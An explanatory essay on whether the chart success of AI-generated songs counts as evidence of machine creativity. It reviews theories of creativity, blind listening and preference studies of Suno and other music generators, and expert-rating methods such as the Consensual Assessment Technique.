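# Audience success as evidence of machine creativity

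## What creativity means and how audience success could be evidence of it

On 13 November 2026, the rock ballad "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached No. 1 on South Korea's most closely watched music chart (Pyo, 2026, *AI music tops local chart*). Its melody, arrangement and vocals came from the AI music service Suno. The song's success raises the question of whether a large audience is evidence that machines can be creative.

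Doubts about machine creativity are older than electronic computers. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Programmers were composing music by computer in the late 1950s, and today a person can type a description of a song and get back a finished recording with vocals. When such a recording becomes a hit, the choices of its many listeners are a kind of evidence that Lovelace's readers never had. How much those choices prove depends on what creativity is and on what else leads people to listen.

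### Originality and value

Writers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of creativity, according to *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021), a survey of work on creative computing. The one researchers call the standard definition requires both originality and effectiveness. Runco and Jaeger (2012) traced it back to the psychology of the 1950s in *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. Simonton (2012) noted in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* that some version of this definition is by far the most common in the research literature, though he also complained that his colleagues had paid too little attention to what they meant by the word "creativity".

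A product is creative when it is both original and valuable. Originality is how far a work departs from what already exists. "Value" is the usual word for the second quality when the product is a work of art, and for a song it might mean that people find it moving or can dance to it. Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A program that picks notes at random will produce new melodies that nobody wants to hear twice, and a note-for-note copy of a great song keeps the song's value but is not original.

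Researchers have argued more about whether creativity requires value than about whether it requires originality. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) collects several objections to the value requirement. The philosopher Berys Gaut observed that a person can be creative in designing instruments of torture, so some theorists take "value" to mean effectiveness for the maker's purpose, good or bad. Audiences can also be slow to recognise value, as they were with Bach and Van Gogh. A few researchers would drop the value requirement. If originality alone made a work creative, popularity would be almost no evidence of creativity, since it is at best a sign that people value the work.

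Originality depends on what a work is compared with. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished what is new to its maker (psychological or P-creativity) from what is new to all of human history (H-creativity). A songwriter who comes up with a chord sequence without knowing that somebody used it fifty years earlier has been only P-creative, whereas Einstein's general relativity was H-creative. It is not obvious how this distinction applies to a music generator. Songwriters have heard only a small fraction of all recorded music, so much of what is new to them is not new to history. A generator may have trained on far more music than any person could hear, so a melody absent from its training data is more likely to be new to history as well. The two sides disagree partly about whether anything can be "new to" such a system in the sense in which an idea is new to a person.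 Listeners use another standard, because they can judge a song's originality only against the songs they know.

The standard definition of creativity sets no minimum for originality. Boden distinguished three ways of producing something new. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, for example by setting a sea shanty to a techno beat. Exploratory creativity finds something untried within an existing style, such as a twelve-bar blues with a turn that no earlier blues has. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style itself, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he stopped writing in keys. Anyone who cites a hit song as evidence of creativity should therefore say which kind it is supposed to show. Nobody expects a chart single to be transformational, and most human hits aren't.

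### Product, process and field

The simplest view is that creativity lies in the product. We judge a song by listening to it, comparing it with others, and asking whether it is original and good. The same test applies to a songwriter and a program, which is one reason research on computational creativity has concentrated on products, as Franceschelli and Musolesi do. They use Boden's criteria, that ideas or artefacts be "new, surprising and valuable", which add surprise to the standard criteria of originality and value.

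The product view leaves out how a thing was made, as two of Gaut's examples show. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes original in form, but nobody calls the crust creative. In the second example, a person walking through a studio knocks over some paints, and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture. Unlike the crust, this person has beliefs and desires, but they never meant to make a picture. Cases like these persuade some theorists that creativity lies in the process, and the psychologist Robert Weisberg defines it as intentional novelty.

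A process view of creativity need not require consciousness. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, sets ten functional requirements for a creative machine. Among other things, the machine must represent the environment in which its work will matter, identify what needs to change there, observe the consequences of what it has made, and revise its knowledge accordingly. Zeng argues that tests of outputs cannot settle whether a machine is creative, because a system could produce something new and useful without doing any of this.

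On the third view, a work's creativity consists in its acceptance by a field of judges. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, reached this view after following a group of young artists for many years. The women in art school showed at least as much creative potential as the men, yet twenty years later several of the men had achieved outstanding recognition and none of the women had. Talent did not explain who became a creative artist. In the lecture *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (1997), Csikszentmihalyi therefore described creativity as happening in a system. An individual makes a change in a domain, which is a body of existing works and rules such as music or physics. The domain's gatekeepers, called the field, then decide whether to accept the change. McIntyre (2009), who applies the model to popular music, quotes Csikszentmihalyi's call for a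 "Copernican" picture of creativity in which the person is no longer at the centre.

Csikszentmihalyi held that until the field has validated an idea, "we might have originality but not creativity". By his account, Van Gogh's canvases had been "the hallucinatingly original works of a sociopathic recluse" a hundred years earlier, and they became creative when later artists, critics and collectors interpreted them by new criteria. He thought whether Van Gogh was creative all along was too metaphysical a question for science. He also doubted that creativity requires any particular state of mind, which challenges the process view. Henri Rousseau and Grandma Moses were trying to paint traditionally and could not paint realistically enough, but they still contributed to the history of art.

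Audience success is strong evidence of creativity on the field view, where acceptance is part of creativity, because a song played across a whole country has won acceptance of some kind. On the product view it is some evidence, mostly of value. It is weak evidence on the process view, since a song would collect the same number of streams whether it came from intention or accident. A generator that used its own streaming figures to revise its next song would come closer to meeting Zeng's requirements, but the evidence would be how it used the figures, however high or low they were. Boden went further and held that whether computers could "really" be creative is not a scientific question. She thought it partly a philosophical worry about meaning and partly "a disguised request for a moral political decision", and if she was right, chart positions could not answer it.

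However, the field view supports the argument from hits less than it first appears to, because the field is seldom the general public. Csikszentmihalyi said that in physics, a very small number of leading professors was enough to certify Einstein's ideas, and hundreds of millions of people took their word for it. Thompson (2015) gives television, radio, the music press, other musicians, engineers and producers as examples of the field for rock records, but not ordinary listeners. Press and public can also disagree. When an apparently AI-generated single became a hit on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) called it a "genuinely terrible synthpop pastiche", denying it both value and originality.

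Csikszentmihalyi's theory is also in tension with his own explanation of what happened to the women artists. He attributed it to external factors that were "inhibiting the expression of creativity in women", which makes sense only if the women had some creativity before any field validated it. Anyone who shares the intuition that creativity can exist before it is validated will want to know whether a work succeeded because of what is in it, and will not treat success alone as settling whether the work is creative.

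### The inference in four steps

People tend to go from a hit to a creative machine in one leap. The argument has at least four steps:

1. Many people chose the work.
2. They chose it for its qualities.
3. Those qualities include originality as well as value.
4. The machine supplied them.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Step 1 can fail because automated accounts can play a song thousands of times with nobody listening, and a song may need few buyers to top a small specialist chart. Step 2 fails when something other than the song brought the audience, such as a promotional campaign, a famous name on the release, or the curiosity effect, which is the attention a work gets because AI made it, whatever its merits.

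Step 3 is the easiest to overlook. Listeners may choose a song because it is well made and sounds comfortably like others they love. They are then choosing it for its qualities, and it has value, but it is not creative by the standard definition.

Step 4 concerns credit, which is hard to assign for the Korean ballad. According to Pyo, two professional songwriters developed the concept, wrote the lyrics, refined the melody and chord progressions that Suno had generated, and corrected the unnatural Korean pronunciation of its vocals. Pyo also reports that the lyrics, which the songwriters wrote, won over listeners in their thirties and forties in particular. Selection also affects credit, because someone who generates fifty versions of a song and releases the best has supplied a good part of the judgement about value, even without writing a note.

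The conclusion needs all four steps, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic gives each step an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If a step fails, this particular success is not evidence of creativity, but the machine may still be creative. For example, it could write a brilliant song that nobody plays, which would fail at step 1.

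### What a measure captures

Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. A long queue outside a bakery might mean that the bread is good, but the shop may be the only one near the station, or have a single slow till, or have been on television the night before. Each of these is a confound, meaning something other than the quality under study that could produce the same result. Counting the queue more carefully would not help, because the doubt is about what the queue is evidence of. Csikszentmihalyi and Robinson, in *Culture, Time, and the Development of Talent*, make the same point about IQ scores and mathematical rankings, which may be reliable and exact without their precision showing anything about the value of what they measure. Even if the queue did prove that the bread was good, it would not prove that the recipe was new or that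 the baker had invented it.

The useful comparison is between two probabilities: how likely a queue of that length is if the bread is excellent, and how likely it is if the bread is ordinary. For songs the corresponding ratio is

P(success | the song is creative) ÷ P(success | the song is not creative).

If creative and uncreative songs reach the top equally often, the ratio is 1 and a hit is no evidence for or against creativity. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more a hit should raise a reasonable person's confidence that the song is creative. Confounds pull the ratio towards 1 because they help both kinds of song succeed.

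Researchers and the music trade gather several kinds of evidence, which bear on different steps of the argument. In a blind test, people judge works without knowing who or what made them. This removes the influence of fame and the curiosity effect, so the test bears mainly on whether people choose a work for its qualities.

In an expert panel, people trained in an art rate works in it, usually independently, and researchers then pool the ratings. Experts know more existing works than most listeners do, so their ratings can help assess originality as well as value.

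Uptake is what audiences do with a released work when they stream, buy, save or share it, and so move it up a chart. It is primarily evidence of whether many people chose the work, and a single figure may combine several kinds of choice. On the Korean television show *Inkigayo*, for example, the weekly winner is the song with the highest combined score for digital music, album sales, social media, viewer votes and broadcast airplay (Pyo, 2026, *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate*).

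## Blind listening tests

Researchers have used three kinds of blind test for music. In a detection test, listeners say which music came from a machine. In a preference test, they say which of two pieces they prefer. In a rating test, they judge how good a piece is, either in general or for a particular purpose such as calming people.

Blind listening tests can measure whether people can tell AI songs from human ones, or which songs they prefer, but these are separate questions, and neither settles whether the songs are good. Two songs can be hard to tell apart because both are forgettable. Listeners can also recognise the AI song and still like it better. And the song they prefer may only be the less dull of two dull songs.

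### Detection

Researchers who study detection have usually generated the AI music themselves. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, instead used songs that ordinary people had made with Suno and posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. They left out joke songs and took their human music from a 2019 collection of independent artists' tracks on Jamendo. The collection predates Suno's release by four years, so none of its songs could have been made with Suno.

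Each participant heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two of the pairs were drawn at random from a pool of five AI songs and five human songs, one of each from pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic music and metal, so a listener might have to compare a metal track with a pop track. The other two came from a set of ten pairs that the researchers had matched for similarity. They compared songs within the same genre, using a program that turns each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings that sound alike. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of possible pairs passed their similarity threshold, and they chose the ten closest that also met their conditions on length and lyrics.

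Participants could answer that the first song was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they could not say. A fifth pair checked that they were paying attention by setting the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against an AI song that begins with the words "This is not a human song". Of the 653 people who logged in during June and July 2025, 504 reached this pair, and 337 of those knew the Beethoven and answered correctly. The researchers also dropped anyone who already knew a song in the other four pairs, which left 308 people and 1,232 answers.

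On random pairs, listeners picked out the AI song 53 per cent of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing (50 per cent). The margin of error is about five points either way, so they may have had some slight ability. On similar pairs they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when the songs had lyrics. These percentages cover only the 57 per cent of answers that named one song as AI. In the rest, listeners said that both songs were AI (20 per cent), that neither was (16 per cent) or that they could not tell (7 per cent), none of which was correct. Across all answers, listeners were right 34 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random among the five options.

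Similar songs are easier to tell apart because a larger share of the differences between them comes from how they were made. A metal track and a pop track differ in nearly every way, mostly for reasons unrelated to who made them. When both are slow electronic songs with similar singers, a slurred consonant or a metallic vowel stands out. The result for songs with lyrics fits this explanation, because participants mentioned voices most when they explained their choices. One listener could hear "the air in the microphone" in a singer's p's and b's. People who answered correctly were also more likely than others to cite vocals, sound or technical quality.

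The effect of similarity rests on only ten pairs, however, and some of those may have been easy for other reasons. When Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for differences in difficulty between pairs, the effect was no longer clear (p = 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten if similarity made no difference), though it was much clearer in their simpler models.

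Participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who had played for less than a year. Already knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Older participants did slightly worse. Formal musical education seemed to make people worse at the task, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed practical experience from the model, probably because the two are closely correlated.

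Other studies have not found that musicians do better. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training. A small AI model trained on one composer's songs wrote some of the melodies, the composer revised the model's output for others, and the composer wrote the rest alone. The listeners' guesses were close to random for the AI and joint melodies. They recognised the composer's own melodies 45 per cent of the time, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. Bare melodies lack singing and studio production, where trained listeners may have an advantage.

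Streaming listeners are less able to recognise AI music than anyone in these experiments, because they hear one song at a time, have no matched human song to compare it with, and aren't asked where it came from. The 53 per cent for random pairs is therefore a better guide than the 66 per cent to whether an audience would notice that a hit was AI-made.

The best-known detection figure comes from the streaming service Deezer (2025), which announced in November 2025 that 97 per cent of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. In an online survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, the polling company Ipsos had played each person three tracks, two by AI and one by people. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated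 music* (2025).

The figure depends heavily on the scoring. At The Verge, O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (2025), explained that anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks counted as failing, so a person who got two out of three right went into the 97 per cent. Somebody who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right with probability

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5 per cent.

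If all 9,000 participants had tossed coins, about 1,125 of them would have passed. In fact only about 270 did. People who hear no difference at all should do about as well as the coins, so the survey does not show that listeners were merely guessing. If a typical listener had the same chance of being right on each track, and the three answers were independent, that chance would have to be about 31 per cent to produce a 3 per cent pass rate. Doing that badly usually means hearing something and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. (A "don't know" option would also have lowered the score, and Deezer's release does not mention whether there was one.)

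O'Brien obtained the three tracks and played them to ten people. One person identified all three correctly, and 43 per cent of the individual guesses were correct. Several listeners told him that one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they took it for a trap and guessed it was real. Under an all-or-nothing scoring rule, a single misleading track can make almost everyone fail, and surveying thousands more people cannot make up for having only three tracks. Later reports mostly omit the scoring rule. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*, for example, reported in 2026 that "only 3% of listeners" could tell the difference.

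A less formal test had results much closer to chance. Longreads' *AI Is Coming for Music Too* (2025) quotes the journalist James O'Donnell, who generated song samples in 12 genres for MIT Technology Review, found similar songs by people, and quizzed his newsroom on which were which. The average score was 46 per cent, and in a few genres, especially instrumental ones, listeners were wrong more often than right.

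### Preference

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) is the largest preference study to include human music. The researchers took descriptions of genre, instrument and mood from Jamendo tracks and gave them to 12 AI music generators. They recruited more than 2,500 paid participants through the research platform Prolific. Participants heard two ten-second instrumental clips that shared a description and had to choose one in answer to the question "What music clip do you prefer?" Separate questions asked which clip better fitted the description.

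Three commercial systems, Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, beat the human tracks. Most of the other generators did much worse, so in mid-2024 the results still depended heavily on which AI made the music. The study collected 7,800 preference votes, 100 for each of the 78 pairings of 13 competitors, so only 300 votes compared human music directly with one of the three winners. The overall ranking also draws on the other pairings.

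Such rankings usually use the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each competitor has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

In *Melody or Machine*, Batra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran blind head-to-head votes among university students and people they knew. The AI service Riffusion was rated 1,106, Udio 1,093, human songs 1,033 and Suno 1,014. Under the standard Elo formula, these ratings give Riffusion about a 60 per cent chance of beating a human song and Suno about 47 per cent. These margins are modest, even though Riffusion ranked first and human songs third.

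These votes may not have measured preference alone. The question was "Which song sounds better overall?", but the instructions told voters to consider how realistic the vocals and instruments sounded. Voters who suspected that a song was AI-made therefore had a reason to mark it down, even if they enjoyed it. Realism mattered to the researchers because they were building software to detect AI music.

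*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a test of 152 listeners in September 2024. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Each listener heard four one-minute instrumental tracks, two calm and two upbeat. Suno made one of each, and a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company, composed the others from the same written briefs. The researchers used Suno's first attempt without any editing. Ray Chaudhuri works for Myndstream, which had a stake in how well its own tracks did.

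One group of listeners saw correct labels, another saw the labels swapped, and a third saw no labels and had to guess. The share of each group that preferred Suno's track was:

| What listeners saw | Calm music | Upbeat music |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 41% | 37% |
| Swapped labels | 72% | 50% |
| No labels | 69% | 39% |

People were significantly more likely to prefer Suno's music when it was labelled as human-made than when it was labelled correctly. Listeners who saw no labels also liked Suno's calm track much more than those who saw correct labels did, but the overall difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

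The unlabelled group's guesses help to explain its preferences. Only 14 per cent of them identified the calm tracks correctly. About four in five thought that the human track was the AI one. As in Deezer's survey, they heard a difference but put the labels the wrong way round. Of the 34 people who preferred Suno's calm track, 32 believed that a human had composed it. They may have liked it and concluded that it was human, or thought it was human and liked it more for that reason. The data can't separate these explanations, but either way it would be misleading to say that those 32 people have a taste for AI music.

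Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri asked listeners which track they preferred and which better conveyed the intended emotion. Across all the groups, 51 per cent of preferences went to Suno and 43 per cent to the human tracks, but 59 per cent of judgements about emotional effect favoured the human tracks and 34 per cent favoured Suno. Of the 20 listeners who heard the tracks unlabelled and preferred Suno's upbeat one, 13 said the human track better conveyed the emotion. The study used only one pair of calm tracks and one pair of upbeat ones, so these results may have more to do with those four recordings than with AI music in general.

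A larger experiment had a similar result for emotion. In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, 300 participants tried to recognise the emotion that a piece was meant to express. They recognised rage in 78 per cent of cases when the music was human-made and in 53 per cent when it was AI-made. The figures were 64 and 42 per cent for ecstasy, but 92 and 88 per cent for grief. A preference test would miss this weakness, because a listener can enjoy a piece without noticing that it was meant to sound furious.

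Listeners form beliefs about who made the music even when the labels are hidden. In the experiment by Chang and Jing, listeners' guesses about a melody's origin were related to how highly they rated it, even among melodies that all came from the AI. Asking for a guess may itself lower ratings. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), Stammer, Strauss and Knees played only AI-made music to 178 people. Some believed they were hearing film soundtracks, while others had to decide whether each piece was by a human or an AI, and the second group liked the music less. A researcher who wants to know what people like should therefore ask that before mentioning AI.

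### Newer models

These comparisons with human music used AI systems that are now old. Grötschla's and Stammer's teams used Suno v3.5 or earlier, and the Reddit songs date from February 2025 or earlier. Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026, according to the reference list of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Many people are comparing the newer systems, but nearly always with one another rather than with human music.

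*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website of the same name that runs such comparisons as "battles". A visitor types in a description of some music, and two AI systems each make a track. The visitor listens to both for at least four seconds, without seeing how long either track is, and then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals which systems made the tracks only after the vote. Visitors choose the descriptions themselves, which makes the task more natural than a survey, but the site's founders expect visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. The battles include no human music, so a system could win every one even if no listener would prefer its tracks to a human song.

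Other 2026 evaluations also mostly compare AI systems with each other rather than with human music. The separate Artificial Analysis Music Arena plays tracks at about the same volume so that a system cannot win just by being louder, according to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026). In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 people with professional experience in music judged blind pairs, and the Qwen system beat Suno v5.5 by 50.3 to 49.7 per cent, effectively a tie. *TuneJury* (2026) combines about 17,500 human-rated pairs of tracks from four collections, but the only comparisons with human music come from Grötschla and colleagues.

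Today's generators would probably do better against human music than Suno v3.5 did, and v3.5 had already beaten independent artists over ten seconds. In expert comparisons for *YuE2* (2026), an open music generator, listeners preferred the best of eight YuE2 songs to Suno v4.5, split almost evenly between it and v5, and preferred v6 to it. This pattern suggests that Suno has kept improving. However, comparisons between generators can't show how v6 would do over a whole song against the best human songwriters.

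Winning a battle may also be a poor guide to popularity. *APEX* (2026) describes a model that predicts how popular AI-made songs will be and how good they sound, and tests whether these predictions can also pick the winners on Music Arena. The best reported score is 0.642, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prediction errors will account for some of the shortfall, but a vote after a few seconds of listening probably doesn't measure exactly the same thing as success with the public.

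### The choice of songs and listeners

The fairness of a blind test depends on how the music is chosen, and the studies above chose it differently. People who post their Suno songs on Reddit presumably post the ones they are proud of, so *Echoes of Humanity* probably used songs that were better than average AI output. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri used Suno's first output, which is a stricter test than normal use because most people who release AI songs can keep generating until they like the result.

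The results of blind tests also depend heavily on which human music they use. Jamendo's independent artists are not the people an AI song has to beat to reach the top of a chart, and beating them in ten-second clips shows only that a generator can match fairly ordinary professional or amateur music. Using hits instead is difficult because listeners would recognise them and the test would no longer be blind. Figueiredo and colleagues excluded anyone who knew even one of the songs. Blind tests therefore tend to leave out the most successful human music, which is the music that matters for the argument from hits. A researcher could avoid this problem by using unreleased songs by successful writers, or hits from a country whose music the listeners don't know.

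Batra and colleagues drew most of their human songs from YouTube recordings that they could match to a large lyrics database, and added human-performed covers. These songs ranked above Suno's, whereas Suno's had comfortably beaten the Jamendo tracks in the other study. The choice of human music is a plausible reason, since the songs Batra and colleagues used may well have been better known than Jamendo's, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

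Short clips probably help the AI. Ten seconds is enough to judge the sound of a recording, but not whether a chorus follows well from its verse. Grötschla and colleagues also removed all vocals and used only the most energetic ten seconds of longer tracks, because several of the generators could only make short instrumentals. But singing is one of the features that make AI music easiest for listeners to recognize. Participants in *Echoes of Humanity* heard songs lasting one and a half to four minutes and spent about three minutes on each pair.

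Nearly all these tests also record a first impression, while hits depend on people wanting to hear a song again. A tune that is pleasant once may be tiresome by the tenth time, and another may take several hearings to like. The closest market equivalent to a test result would be a song's appeal, the share of people who keep, buy or replay it after coming across it. A forced choice between two clips measures this poorly, because one clip wins even if the listener would have skipped both.

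Using paid listeners is a smaller problem. They are listening for the money and may rush, but researchers can check for that. Grötschla and colleagues included a pair that set a good recording against static, and the Beethoven pair served the same purpose. Correcting for who takes part is harder. Grötschla's participants were all fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services, so their tastes are little evidence of what older listeners, who also buy and stream music, prefer.

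Advertising, fame and automated plays cannot affect the result of a blind test. Each song also gets the same exposure as its rivals, which never happens on a streaming service. So when listeners in a blind test prefer AI music to human music, the most likely explanation is something they heard or inferred from what they heard. That makes these tests good evidence that people can choose AI music for its qualities, at least over short clips and against little-known artists.

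Blind listening tests are much weaker evidence of originality. Listeners in the preference studies were never asked how new the music was, so a pleasant imitation could win all of them. In *Echoes of Humanity*, "generic" was among the words the researchers used most often to sum up listeners' comments on the songs, and one participant thought a song sounded human because it was "less like other human songs you hear normally".

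## Expert judgement, and where general readers disagree

Experts are better able than most listeners to judge originality, which blind listening tests rarely measure. They also resemble the small field of judges in Csikszentmihalyi's theory. Professional panels in music have mostly compared AI systems with one another, so the best evidence on whether experts and the public agree comes from studies of writing. Panels that judge ideas and designs help show how far to trust expert ratings.

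### The Consensual Assessment Technique

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published a way to measure the creativity of products without first settling what creativity is. Her Consensual Assessment Technique rests on a working definition: a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In her early studies children made paper collages and artists judged them. Researchers who follow the method closely take these steps:

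1. They set everyone the same task and choose one that allows many different results, such as a collage or a short poem.
2. They recruit judges who know the domain well.
3. They have each judge work alone, without training and without hearing what the others think.
4. They ask how creative each work is, but do not define "creative".
5. They ask the judges to compare the works with one another and not with masterpieces, since a child's collage would always look poor beside a Matisse.
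6. They show the works to each judge in a different random order, so that no work always comes last, when the judges are tired, or always follows the best one.
7. They have the judges rate other qualities too, such as technical skill, to check that "creative" does not simply mean "well made".
8. They calculate how closely the judges agreed. If agreement is high, they average the ratings and use the average as the measure of creativity.

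The method depends on step 4, in which the researchers give the judges no definition. If they supplied one, agreement might only show that the judges could follow instructions. When judges who have not conferred or been told what to look for still pick out the same works, the most likely cause is something in the works themselves.

The technique produces a single rating, which Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, present as an alternative to scoring novelty, value and surprise separately, since people often disagree about those. A single rating is less useful for the argument from hits, because readers can't tell how much of a high score the judges gave for originality and how much for value. Still, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), several teams of AI researchers who evaluate scientific ideas pool expert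 scores in this way to reduce the bias of any one expert.

### How researchers measure agreement

People who guess will also agree some of the time. Suppose two critics go through 100 pairs of songs and each picks the better song in every pair. If both toss coins, they will still agree on about 50 pairs. The statistic kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

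Critics who agree on 80 of the 100 pairs have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is moderate for values between 0.41 and 0.60 and slight for values up to 0.20.

Chance agreement rises when the choices are lopsided. If two critics each pick the human song over the AI one in 90 of 100 pairs, they will agree on about 82 pairs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Agreement on 80 pairs would then give a kappa slightly below zero. For panels of three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement across every pair of judges. For ratings on a scale, many use Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 also means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

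Individual judges of creative work tend to agree only a little. In *PainterBench* (2026), agreement among paid online raters (alpha) was 0.25 on how creative drawings were and 0.40 on how recognisable they were.

Averaging several judges helps, because their quirks partly cancel out. If one judge's ratings have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the average of five judges' ratings has a reliability of about 0.68. But if individual ratings are very noisy, their average is still unreliable. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short literary texts in Persian, and the reliability of their average was only 0.49 for creativity. For originality it was 0.40, the lowest of the six qualities they rated, which implies about 0.12 for a single rater. One reader's opinion of a text's originality would therefore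 be a poor guide to another's.

Measures of agreement between judges can't show that the judges are right, because the judges may share a bias. Ten critics who all dislike electronic music, for example, would probably all rate a techno track poorly.

### Ideas without their style

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, adapted Amabile's technique to compare groups of people with groups of AI agents. They recruited 462 people, largely through university mailing lists, and formed 114 teams of three or six. Each team worked on three problems and had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each. Some problems were practical, such as reducing plastic waste, and others were deliberately odd, such as coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The AI teams consisted of language models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and o3,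 and most teams discussed and revised their ideas before settling on one.

Five trained judges scored 341 human ideas and 4,541 AI ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing which were which. Hu and colleagues put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them, so an idea needed both qualities to do well, as the standard definition of creativity requires. The AI ideas averaged 0.297 and the human ideas 0.151, a gap of one and a half standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen AI idea would beat a randomly chosen human one about 86 per cent of the time. The whole advantage came from novelty, where the AI teams scored 0.53 against 0.31. The usefulness scores were 0.58 and 0.57, a difference that chance could easily explain.

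The best single idea also came from an AI team, but the AI side had 13 times as many ideas and so more chances to produce a brilliant one. Comparing the top 5 per cent of each group is fairer, and the AI teams still led by 0.53 to 0.37.

The procedure departed from Amabile's in several ways. The judges received definitions of novelty and usefulness, practised on 80 ideas for each problem, and met to settle on common standards. Their averaged ratings were highly reliable, at 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness, but some of that agreement came from this preparation. All five judges also saw the ideas in the same random order, so an idea that looked dull because it followed a brilliant one would look dull to all of them. This raises agreement without making the ratings more accurate. Neither departure explains why AI ideas scored higher, because AI and human ideas were mixed at random and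 the judges did not know which were which.

Before the judging, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea, human or AI, in about 100 words of plain third-person prose, without jargon, invented brand names or other mannerisms that might reveal its origin. The judges therefore had to assess what each idea proposed and could not be swayed by how well it was written. That is sensible for a plan to reduce plastic waste, which can be reworded without changing the plan. It would not work for a poem or a song, because the wording of a lyric and the sound of a voice are much of what people value in a song. The rewriting may also have helped the human teams by tidying up hurried proposals, or hurt them by removing unusual thoughts.

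The result is therefore good evidence that AI systems can produce ideas that trained judges find new, at least compared with the ideas of volunteers who had 12 minutes to think. It is much weaker evidence about art. Hu and colleagues expect that fields of "pure aesthetic judgment" may need different measures.

### When professionals disagree

Amabile's method treats disagreement between judges as a sign that the measurement has failed, but *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) treats some of it as information about taste. For the benchmark, 28 professionals from Contra, a network of independent designers, video editors and other creative workers, made about 15,000 judgements of AI-made advertisements, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. They chose between pairs of outputs, explained their choices, and rated each output for how well it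 followed the instructions, how usable it was and how good it looked.

Reviewers agreed more about whether an output had followed the instructions than about how it looked. They agreed about illegible text and broken layouts, but once an output was technically sound, their rankings increasingly followed personal taste. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought the same image looked cheap.

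Agreement among reviewers also changed between the first ideas and the final polish. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on a ranking to 1 for complete agreement. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 at the final stage, where reviewers checked details like lettering and contrast. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the end all the systems made acceptable pages and the rankings depended mostly on taste.

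Overall agreement among reviewers was low. Hopkins and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for 60 combinations of AI system, type of work and stage, and it was below 0.2 in 37 of them. With about five reviewers for each type of work, some of that disagreement is surely noise. Showing the same people the same works again months later would separate taste from carelessness, since real tastes should persist. The reviewers' written explanations are weaker evidence, but they suggest that reviewers had reasons for differing. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly calls disagreement a structural property of creative evaluation.

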